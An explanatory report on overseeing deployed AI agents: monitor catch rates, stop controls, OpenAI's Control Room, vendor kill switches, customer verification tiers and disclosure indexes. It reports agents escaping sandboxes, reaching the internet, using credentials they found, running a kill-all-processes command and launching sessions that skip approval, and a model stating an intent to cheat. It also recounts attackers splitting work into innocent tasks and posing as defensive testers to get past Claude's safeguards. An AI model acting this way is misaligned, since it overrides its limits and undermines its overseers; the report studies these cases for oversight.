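It is less clear how much of this protects a customer's agent. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, and in all internal ones where the model has tools. A business running Codex cannot tell from this whether its own sessions are monitored. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) mainly covers traffic inside the company, with one section on outside use of Astra. OpenAI's clearest rule on human review also comes from its own research. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

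### How much the monitors catch

Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks and gave the monitor ten tries at each. Axios reports that the monitor never caught half of them and caught only 8 every time, so it must have caught the other 12 on some tries. The company's headline catch rate of 50 per cent therefore seems to include every attack caught at least once in ten tries. The monitor may get only one try at a real attack. Its average catch rate on a single try in the test must lie between 23 and 47 per cent, depending on how often it caught those 12.

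These figures come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is several models old, and Anthropic designed the attacks specially. They are still more informative than a statement that monitoring is in place. METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of that incident, so a miss would have been surprising.

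An unplanned case in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed earlier misbehaviour by the long-task model. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out, so its low severity was partly due to luck.

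All of these monitors work better on a model that reveals what it is doing. OpenAI calls this monitorability and gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. The model that split the token also said what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. If a model left out its intention, a reviewer would have much less evidence.

### How far each stop control reaches

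Once someone has noticed a problem, what they can halt depends on who they are.

| Action | What it halts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| User presses stop | The current task | Submitted payments, sent messages, programs the agent has started |
| Deployer switches off one agent | That agent, for the whole company | Other agents, including any it has given work to |
| Deployer switches off all its agents | Every agent on its register | Agents that staff installed without telling anyone |
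| Deployer revokes credentials | New access to the service in question | The agent itself, with whatever access it has left |
| Agent developer suspends the account | The customer's agents in that product | The same customer's agents in other products |
| Model provider cuts off output | Any further planning by the model | Programs already running, and copies of the model on other people's computers |

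Of the ways to stop an agent, a user's stop button covers the least. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, and somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. The agent may also have started another program. In another of the misses that OpenAI rated as low severity, the model launched a second Codex session inside the first, using a setting that skips approval requests. Whether a stop button on the outer session would end the inner one depends on how the product handles programs that an agent starts.

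Deployers can usually stop a whole agent, for example with the "Active" switch on Microsoft's Payables Agent. A deployer that runs dozens of agents will want to stop a faulty one without stopping the others. The start-up JetStream Security sells a product for this, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Giving an agent an identity separate from its user's also helps. Microsoft told The Indian Express (*Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*) that a company can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it.

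Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the agent ignores its instructions, because the bank or accounting software refuses its requests. Salesforce's integration business, MuleSoft, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources an agent needs, Axios reports. An agent that loses a credential is still running, though, and may look for another way to get access. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, some models used credentials they found outside their sandbox. A deployer that revokes one credential should therefore check what else the agent could find.

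Suspending an account stops everything the customer runs in that product and doesn't require the customer's cooperation. This is useful when the customer is causing the harm, but disruptive when the customer's agent has merely malfunctioned. People run OpenClaw on their own machines, so there is no account with the agent's developer to suspend.

A model provider can stop an agent at the most basic level by cutting off its access to the model, because the agent cannot decide what to do next without the model's output. But a script that is already deleting files can finish without the model. An agent built to work with several models might switch to a competitor's. If the model is openly available, the provider cannot cut off copies that other people run.

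In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance saying, according to Gulf News, that emergency controls may have to restrict an agent's network access and cut its link to the infrastructure running its model, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. By that standard, a deployer needs more than a stop button in the product. It must also be able to cut off the network and the model, so it has to know which model service each agent uses and which systems the agent can reach. The NCSC also recommends giving agents access only to what their tasks need, and watching for attempts to gain more. Microsoft's register and task-by-task permissions, as Microsoft describes them, fit this advice fairly well. A deployer using a consumer product such as ChatGPT agent has less control, because OpenAI hosts the computer on which the agent runs.

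### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the most detailed public description of a stop control, but customers don't use the system it describes. The service tracks model use across the company's research and stops model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how a monitoring system can stop a research job through Control Room. When a researcher starts a training run or an evaluation, Control Room gives the job an identification number. The job sends this number with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, and the engine then rejects the job's requests.

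Stopping a job does not depend on the job's own code. OpenAI chose this design because research code is scattered and changes constantly, whereas the engines share a few central code paths. If Control Room goes down, the engines reject all requests. The 35 seconds is a maximum and results from a cache, which is there so that the engines don't have to send every query to the central service. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

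In what appears to be the September case, the monitor and the human reviewer worked as intended, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room fixes the failure to stop automatically, but the confusion about whether to stop is a matter of rules and training.

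CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running after Control Room has cut it off from the model. It also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often the company has used it or how many halts were false alarms. The 35-second figure is unusually specific, but it is based only on OpenAI's own statement.

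It also applies only to research. OpenAI serves customers from more centralised infrastructure, which already had tools for taking down a model deployment. Those tools could stop a customer's agent, but a deployment normally serves many customers, so using them to stop a single invoice agent would be extreme.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute, its monitor needs five minutes to detect a problem, and the halt takes 35 seconds. The agent completes 100 actions before the problem is detected and about 12 more during the halt, so even an instant halt would only reduce the total from about 112 to 100.

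The calculation also assumes that somebody gives the order the moment the alert arrives. The table adds time for a decision.

| Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to halt | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | None | 100 |
| 5 minutes | None | 35 seconds | 112 |
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | 372 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 712 |

The third row uses the detection and review times from OpenAI's September case and optimistically assumes that the reviewer stopped the run on opening the alert. Stopping it actually took two and a half hours, which would have allowed about 3,000 actions at the same pace. The last row assumes that staff take the full half hour OpenAI gives them to rule out a false alarm. In all of these cases the halt is the smallest part of the delay, so a company that wants to limit the damage should usually work on detection and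 decision first. According to The Next Web, OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved, which would remove the decision time.

The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to the harm it does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed more than a day to do the worst of their damage after the new monitor would have raised its alert, so even a slow stop could have prevented it. An invoice agent can do its damage with one bank transfer, perhaps as its third action. No stop control is fast enough to prevent that, so the deployer has to rely on an approval gate or a payment limit.

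### Stop controls that other companies sell

Several security and hardware companies now sell products for stopping an agent that someone else built. Three of the best-known products work at different points. The descriptions below are the vendors' claims.

| Product | Where it acts | What sets it off | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | Between the agent and its model | An administrator | On sale, with wider controls still to come |
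| Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions | The agent's access rights | A change in the task, or its end | Preview, as of 17 November 2026 |
| Nvidia's Sentry | A separate processor beside the agent's computer | The agent trying to cross a set boundary | Part of a reference design, on Nvidia's BlueField-4 hardware |

CrowdStrike, a security company, launched the AI Kill Switch in early November as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. In the launch announcement, CrowdStrike promises that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from starting again and cut off its network access. It says termination is available now at the AI gateway, a server through which a company routes its agents' requests to language models, and will come "soon" to the endpoint, the laptop or server where the agent runs. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls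 Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch can block an agent's access to its models through the gateway, while controls on endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) elsewhere describes the launch as providing quick control over model access and a foundation for later containment.

So for now the product resembles Control Room, except that the deployer operates it. As with Control Room, programs that the agent has already started can keep running. The product can block only requests that pass through the gateway, so it would not cover an employee's agent that connects directly to a model. It could still help users of at least one well-known agent, because CrowdStrike (2026) agreed with OpenAI in September to extend Falcon Guardian to Codex.

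Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions are meant to reduce the need to stop an agent outright. The agent gets only the authority it needs for an approved task, and that authority shrinks or expires as the task changes or ends. It can never exceed what the agent's user may do, and a company can require a person's approval for more consequential actions. A companion feature continuously scores each agent's risk. If the score changes, the system can limit the agent's access, block particular actions, ask for human approval or stop the agent, according to JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos* (2026). Dynamic Permissions were still in preview in mid-November, according to Bradley's *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (2026).

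Help Net Security objects that the right permissions do not prevent prompt injection. An invoice agent, for example, needs permission to pay suppliers, so it could pay the wrong one while staying within its task.

Nvidia claims the fastest stop. Sentry runs on a separate processor from the agent, so an agent that takes over its own machine should still be unable to switch Sentry off. If the agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry quarantines and stops it "in milliseconds", according to Nvidia's statement as reproduced by IT-Online, which includes no test results to support the figure. The figure is plausible because a processor that already monitors the agent's traffic can refuse a forbidden connection almost at once, without waiting for a person to investigate. But the speed applies only to boundaries that someone has defined beforehand, and a payment to a forger through the usual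 bank connection would not cross any of them.

These products therefore complement one another more than they compete. Sentry would suit an agent that tries to break out, and CrowdStrike's switch suits an agent that someone has judged to be misbehaving. Microsoft's permissions limit what either agent could do in the meantime.

### Whether an emergency stop should be a last resort

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in November 2026 that emergency stops should be a last resort. This makes practical sense, because a company that halts its invoice agent mid-run has to find out which payments went through, correct half-finished records and check for scheduled work before restarting anything. Alarms are also sometimes false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor for long sessions cautious,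 and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less. A narrower measure is often enough, such as removing the agent's permission to make payments while letting it continue to read invoices.

Supporters of a broad stop reply that a narrow measure works only if someone knows what has gone wrong. When investigators cannot yet tell which agent is responsible or what it has reached, a broad stop may be the only safe move, and a company that has never practised one will hesitate, as OpenAI's staff did in September. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, also argues that companies will give agents more work if they are sure they can stop them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called for an emergency brake in October, days before his company announced its new controls. Both men's companies sell such controls, so their arguments call for some caution, though they may still be right.

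Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga thinks the debate puts too much weight on the ability to stop an agent. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," Parnes told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, arguing that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. The delay calculation supports this, since most of the 112 actions took place before anyone could have stopped the agent.

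Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much harm a false alarm does. If an alert has a 10 per cent chance of being real, halting at once is worthwhile, on average, only if the harm it would prevent is more than nine times the harm a needless halt would do. A needless halt could do a lot of harm when the agent handles a hospital's scheduling, so waiting for a second opinion may be right. It does almost no harm when the agent sorts marketing emails.

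Developers can also make halting an agent less disruptive. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions pauses the model and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. This makes it practical to pause early and often, but like an approval gate, it relies on the user to stay attentive.

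## What developers say about who may use an agent and for what

Customer restrictions limit who can get access to an agent and what they may do with it. Unlike guardrails and stop controls, they apply before the agent is running. A security firm that wants to build on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI may face four kinds of restriction. It has to accept a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. It must be in a country where the provider offers its service, and Anthropic also looks at who owns the firm. It may have to prove its identity. If it wants the model to do work that the safeguards normally block, such as writing an exploit for an authorised test, it can apply for a tier that gives verified customers looser safeguards.

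A usage policy depends on customers following it, so by itself it can't stop anyone willing to break it. With the other restrictions, a provider can refuse a customer if its checks are good enough.

### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, whether through Claude Code, the API, a cloud company or another business's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Users are responsible for making sure that the agents they build or deploy comply, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems, so a company cannot excuse a forbidden action by saying that the agent chose it.

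Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what this rules out. Customers may not have agents flood a server with traffic, build copies of real websites, report people in bulk through abuse forms, or use someone's stored credentials to get into that person's account without authorisation. Anthropic published the examples alongside its *Usage policy update*, which also added a section on breaking into computers and networks.

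The policy has stricter rules for uses that could seriously affect a person, such as decisions on credit, insurance, housing or employment. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Some favourable outcomes are exempt. Where the law allows, an insurer's agent may pay a claim in full without human review, but may not refuse the claim or reduce the payment. An agent that pays business suppliers would normally fall outside these rules, because it does not advise or decide about an individual.

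For machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic requires both operating limits that do not depend on the model's output and a person who can stop the equipment at any time. Hong and colleagues' results also support fixed limits of this kind.

Anthropic can see the text the model produces, but not whether a qualified person at the insurer read it. It monitors for violations and may warn a customer, slow or limit its access, or suspend or close its account. It does not say how many violations lead to each penalty. It may also agree on different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so the public policy does not show what every customer may do.

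### Countries and owners

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and may block accounts that use the API or offer it to others anywhere else. A company can get around a location-based rule like this by opening an office in a permitted country.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) acknowledged that companies from restricted countries, including China, were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including those more than 50 per cent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies based in such regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report of a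 growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls on US technology.

The word "indirectly" can be read in two ways. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48 per cent of the software firm, just under the threshold. Tracing control from one company to the next puts the firm over the threshold, because each owner has a majority of the company below it. The broader wording about control would probably cover this firm either way. Finding out who owns the firm is harder, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic checks.

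Governments can also limit access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls applied for a time to the earlier Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved it.

### Identity checks

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025 and limited some advanced models to those that completed it, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process. An individual presents an original government ID, and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A business gives its legal name, address and activities, and may have to supply a tax or registration number. OpenAI may check these details against official registers and screen the business for risk.

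Without the limit of one verification per person, somebody with a single passport could verify a new organisation each time OpenAI closed the last one.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, run by an outside company, Persona Identities. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic says it may ask for ID when someone uses "certain capabilities" or during routine account checks. The consultancy Forrester said in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that Anthropic did not specify which uses trigger a check. An Anthropic spokesperson later narrowed this somewhat, saying that a summer 2026 change to the company's privacy policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic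 updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. These users can keep their accounts by showing ID.

OpenAI says that nobody can manually override the result of a check and that it will give no further details about a decision, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a solo developer said that the software reported success, but they were then rejected without a reason or a second attempt. This is a single account, and the cause could be as simple as the developer's region. Anthropic, by contrast, allows several attempts and then offers a contact form. Customers it has banned can appeal while logged in to the banned account, although Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* warns of slower replies than normal. Neither company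 reports on its help pages how many people fail a check or win an appeal.

An ID check is good evidence that a particular person took part in it on a particular day. It is much weaker evidence of who uses the account a month later, and it shows almost nothing about what that user intends to do.

### Tiers with fewer safeguards

Identity checks matter most where they give access to something other customers cannot have. Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Only customers that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards. They get access through one programme for security work and another for the life sciences.

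Anthropic has quickly widened access to its Mythos models. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to the first, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Since October, individuals such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for a reward) have also been able to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

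| Tier | Who may apply | What the applicant has to show | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, the nature of the security work, basic account security | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also a record of authorised attack testing and stricter security, including background checks on staff | 75 users |
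| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and what the tier below prevents them from doing | 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adults applying for themselves | Identity and the planned defensive work; individuals also need a hardware security key | Normally standard safeguards on the strongest general models |
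| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, security capabilities and planned work | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

Both companies keep some restrictions in place for approved customers. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and it keeps its biology safeguards on for customers approved only for security work. OpenAI leaves the looser settings off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the user then turns them on for a request. This reduces the chance of accidentally running an ordinary coding task with weaker safeguards.

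Anthropic sets unusually specific evidence requirements for Red Team Access. An established testing firm needs one of these in its own name: a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident-response teams, authority to assign entries in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed there. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent redacted report or client reference. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

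Some of these requirements are stronger than others. An outsider can confirm an accreditation with the body that issued it. A CVE credit is becoming easier to earn, since a model that is good at finding flaws could help an applicant get one. Anthropic asks the organisation to declare that it has its own security measures, such as background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's console enforces a few technical conditions, such as the ban on long-lived API keys, and the limit on the number of users. If a customer exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it is back within the limit.

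Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team reviews are currently taking longer. Two days is probably enough to verify a person's identity but leaves little time to investigate their purpose. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring customers after approval. The programme requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can look for misuse, and people may review the alerts. Some organisations with an existing exemption can join without that retention, which leaves less evidence if someone uses their account to cause harm.

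Anthropic's page describes no appeal for refused applicants, but they can apply again after seven days. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general reasons for refusal, including the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. The current version omits that list, so applicants now have less information about why they might be refused. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

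OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but does not say how much each counts. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, according to the company's troubleshooting page. Individuals who remove their hardware key can also lose access and then have to verify their identity again.

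OpenAI also reports on the same page that it found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts in the Blue tier, and apologised. People who want access back must reapply under the current rules. OpenAI does not state how many accounts the fault affected, how long it lasted, or whether it had let in people who should have been refused. Those facts would be the most useful for judging how well the verification process works.

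Neither company publishes the number of applications, approvals, refusals or withdrawals in its description of these programmes. A reader can therefore learn what an applicant must submit, but not what share of applications each company rejects.

### How a restriction travels down the chain

A model provider has a contract with the company that builds an agent on its model, but usually not with that company's customers, so it applies its rules to them through the agent developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both Anthropic's customer, such as an agent developer, and that customer's users to follow the usage policy, the rules on supported regions and any terms for a particular service.

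Knack, which sells tools for building business applications, lists terms for its AI builder that include Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's rules on countries. For its AI support feature, it adds policies from Google, Microsoft and Intercom. A small manufacturer that builds an invoice agent with such tools accepts rules from several companies it has never dealt with, and it probably has not read them all. Anthropic cannot identify the manufacturer from the list, so if the manufacturer misuses the model, Anthropic may at first see only unusual traffic from Knack.

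Providers do not rely on this chain of contracts when they loosen safeguards. A customer using Claude through another company's coding tool has to get an enrolment link from that company and then apply directly to Anthropic for looser safeguards. The agent developer can also limit who may apply this way. A reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, says that only enterprise teams can use the programme through Cursor, although Anthropic accepts individuals who apply directly.

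A company that Anthropic has approved to use the model for its own security work needs a separate approval for each service or product it offers clients. A testing firm can apply to have its own staff use the model on a client's systems, as long as the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product if customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts.

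Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while someone who can receive only a suggested patch has much less to work with. Part of the customer restriction therefore acts as a guardrail, because the product limits what an unvetted person can get out of the model. This depends on the product's design, since withholding direct access would offer little protection if text hidden in a customer's code could make the model produce an exploit and present it as a patch.

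OpenAI similarly bars ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into products, but lets approved security companies use the models on behalf of clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the model stays with the partner company and that safeguards "can include" identity verification, logging and human oversight. Because "can include" is a weak commitment, a partner's client would have to ask which measures apply to its own contract.

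The chain is shorter for an open-source agent such as OpenClaw. A user who connects it to their own Anthropic account is directly bound by Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic can close the account. If they connect it to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, there may be no account to close. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the company that released the model sees none of the traffic. Country limits, identity checks and tiers don't work here because they all depend on a service that can refuse a request.

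### What the enforcement record shows

The best-documented failure of these restrictions involves Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used the agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations.

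Anthropic did not offer Claude in China and already prohibited hacking, but neither the country limit nor the usage policy kept this group out. The accounts later helped Anthropic connect separate pieces of activity and cut them off. The case also helps explain the verification programmes. Claude could not check a claim about a security firm typed into a prompt, whereas a reviewer can look the firm up. An attacker would then need a convincing fake firm or access to a real one.

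Resellers can get around even a good identity check by opening accounts that pass verification and forwarding other people's requests through them, so the provider doesn't know who is giving the instructions. Anthropic's usage policy bans this, and mentions services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or disguise which product they come from. The trade continues despite the ban. Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The finding shows that some attackers use resold access, but not what share of attacks depended on it. An attacker who loses a resold account could also turn to one of the open models.

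Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a more lasting way around customer restrictions. It takes a great many requests, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The agencies represent one side in a commercial and political rivalry. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, and that people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons for their progress. But if the agencies are even roughly right, companies from a region that Anthropic does not serve obtained very large quantities of model outputs. Closing their accounts would not undo that, because a model trained on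 the outputs can retain some of the original's abilities without any of its customer restrictions. If its developer releases it openly, anyone can run it.

Companies also report the accounts they remove. OpenAI, for example, announced the removal of accounts from China and North Korea shortly before it introduced organisation verification. Such reports often describe methods of abuse that other companies can watch for. They show that a company enforces its rules at least some of the time, but not how much abuse it misses.

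Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for hacking. It caught 80 per cent of such accounts if there were 1,250, but only 1 per cent if there were 100,000. The provider doesn't know the total because it can't count the accounts it failed to detect. If bans rise to 2,000 the next year, abuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or one persistent attacker may have opened the extra 1,000 accounts.

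Besides counting the abusive accounts it finds, a provider could estimate how many it misses. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. A provider could do the same with two independent ways of detecting abuse. If one method finds 400 abusive accounts, the other finds 300, and 60 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000. Together the two methods found 640, so about two-thirds remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless attackers, which is likely. A provider could also hire testers to apply with false papers or to resell access, and report how many got through out of the known number of attempts.

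### For and against checking customers

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks argue that people behave more carefully when a company knows who they are. This is plausible for an employee or a small-time fraudster with a reputation to protect, but less so for a state-backed group that can supply its own identity documents.

A stronger argument for verifying customers is that the provider can then link a harmful action to a person or company, if it can match the action to an account. An identity check would not have connected the two investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would give investigators somewhere to start in a case involving an unknown customer. If the customer had bought resold access, they would at least find the reseller.

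Checks also make abuse more expensive, especially when combined with monitoring. Suppose a verified account costs an attacker $300 on the black market. The check adds 30 cents to the cost of each task if the account survives for 1,000 tasks, but $15 if monitoring gets it closed after 20. That increase might stop mass fraud, but it would be unlikely to deter someone trying to break into a bank.

Identity checks largely burden legitimate users, who have to hand over a passport and perhaps a photograph of their face. A theft of those records could harm them for years, since a face is hard to replace. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data and that Persona must delete it within set limits, but its help page does not give the period. Security researchers face a further risk because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws, and Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for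 30 days by default. Keeping the data helps Anthropic catch misuse, but the data would also be valuable to an attacker.

Some legitimate users cannot qualify. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and both companies require a physical ID. A testing firm founded six months ago may struggle to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, however skilled its staff. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier, so a foreign electric utility's access depends partly on US officials. Refusals without reasons make this worse, because honest applicants cannot correct mistakes they do not know about. Companies have a reason to withhold detailed criteria, which would show attackers what to forge. That reason is stronger for fraud detection details than for broad eligibility rules, which Anthropic published in October without apparent difficulty.

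Someone who is refused access to Mythos can also try a reseller, a rival company or an open-weight model. How much this weakens the case for checks depends on how much better the restricted model is than the alternatives. Checking every customer of an agent that pays invoices would do little to prevent misuse, because the alternatives are good enough. But if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws better than anything openly available, refusing access leaves an attacker with a less capable model, though only until others match it.

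Anthropic makes a version of this argument, saying that its first restricted release gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. On this view, a check that some attackers get past can still be worthwhile if it delays most of them for long enough. Its value would depend on how long the delay lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time, which a count of banned accounts does not measure.

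## Counts of what developers publish

Most of the documents discussed so far come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which publish more about their agents than most companies do. To find out what the rest of the market discloses, researchers have checked the public documents of many products against a fixed list of questions and counted the answers. They did not test the products, so the counts show how often developers have written about a control, but not whether it works.

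### Two editions of the AI Agent Index

For the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues filled in 33 fields for each of 67 systems. They drafted each entry from public sources and asked the developer for corrections. The response rate was 36 per cent.

| What the developer had made public | Systems | Share of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| A safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
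| External safety evaluations | 6 | 9.0% |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 | 7.5% |

The figure for code across all 67 systems overstates how often companies released it, because academic groups released code for 16 of their 18 systems. Companies released code for 17 of their 49, or 35 per cent.

Staufer and colleagues covered fewer products in more depth in the 2025 edition, with 45 fields for each of 30 products. A product had to be general-purpose, open to the public and usable without software engineering skills. It also needed either a wide following or a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers filled in the entries, each taking particular fields across all the products. This helps keep the standard for a field, such as stop controls, consistent across products.

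A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 (under 3 per cent). This rate doesn't measure how often two people working separately would disagree, because a reviewer who can see an existing entry is more likely to accept it. The team also used GPT-5.2 to search for errors, and a person checked each of its suggestions.

Staufer and colleagues sent the companies draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. They report that 23 per cent responded and that only four gave substantive comments. Few of the entries therefore had a serious check from the people who know the products best. The researchers attribute the drop in the response rate from 2024 to the absence of academic groups, which had often replied.

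### What the 2025 edition found for each control

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17 per cent. In the safety category, which has eight fields per product, they found none for 135 of 240, or 56 per cent. In the other categories, they found none for 92 of 1,110, or 8 per cent, partly because those categories include fields that could hardly be blank, such as the product's name and website.

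Business platforms had the highest share of blanks in the safety category, at 66 per cent, followed by browser agents at 60 per cent and chat agents at 44 per cent. The counts for individual controls vary widely.

| Control or check | Finding among the 30 products |
|---|---|
| Guardrails | 9 have none documented |
| Sandbox | 9 document one |
| Action trace | 10 show a detailed trace; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
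| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a rate limit |
| Stop control | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 that act autonomously document none |
| Internal safety tests | 25 disclose no results |
| Third-party testing | 23 have no information; 3 have documented tests |
| Reporting of security flaws | 18 run a bug bounty or disclosure programme |

The four autonomous products with no documented stop control are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and the workflow tool n8n. Another 20 products have a documented control, and the remaining six are in neither group.

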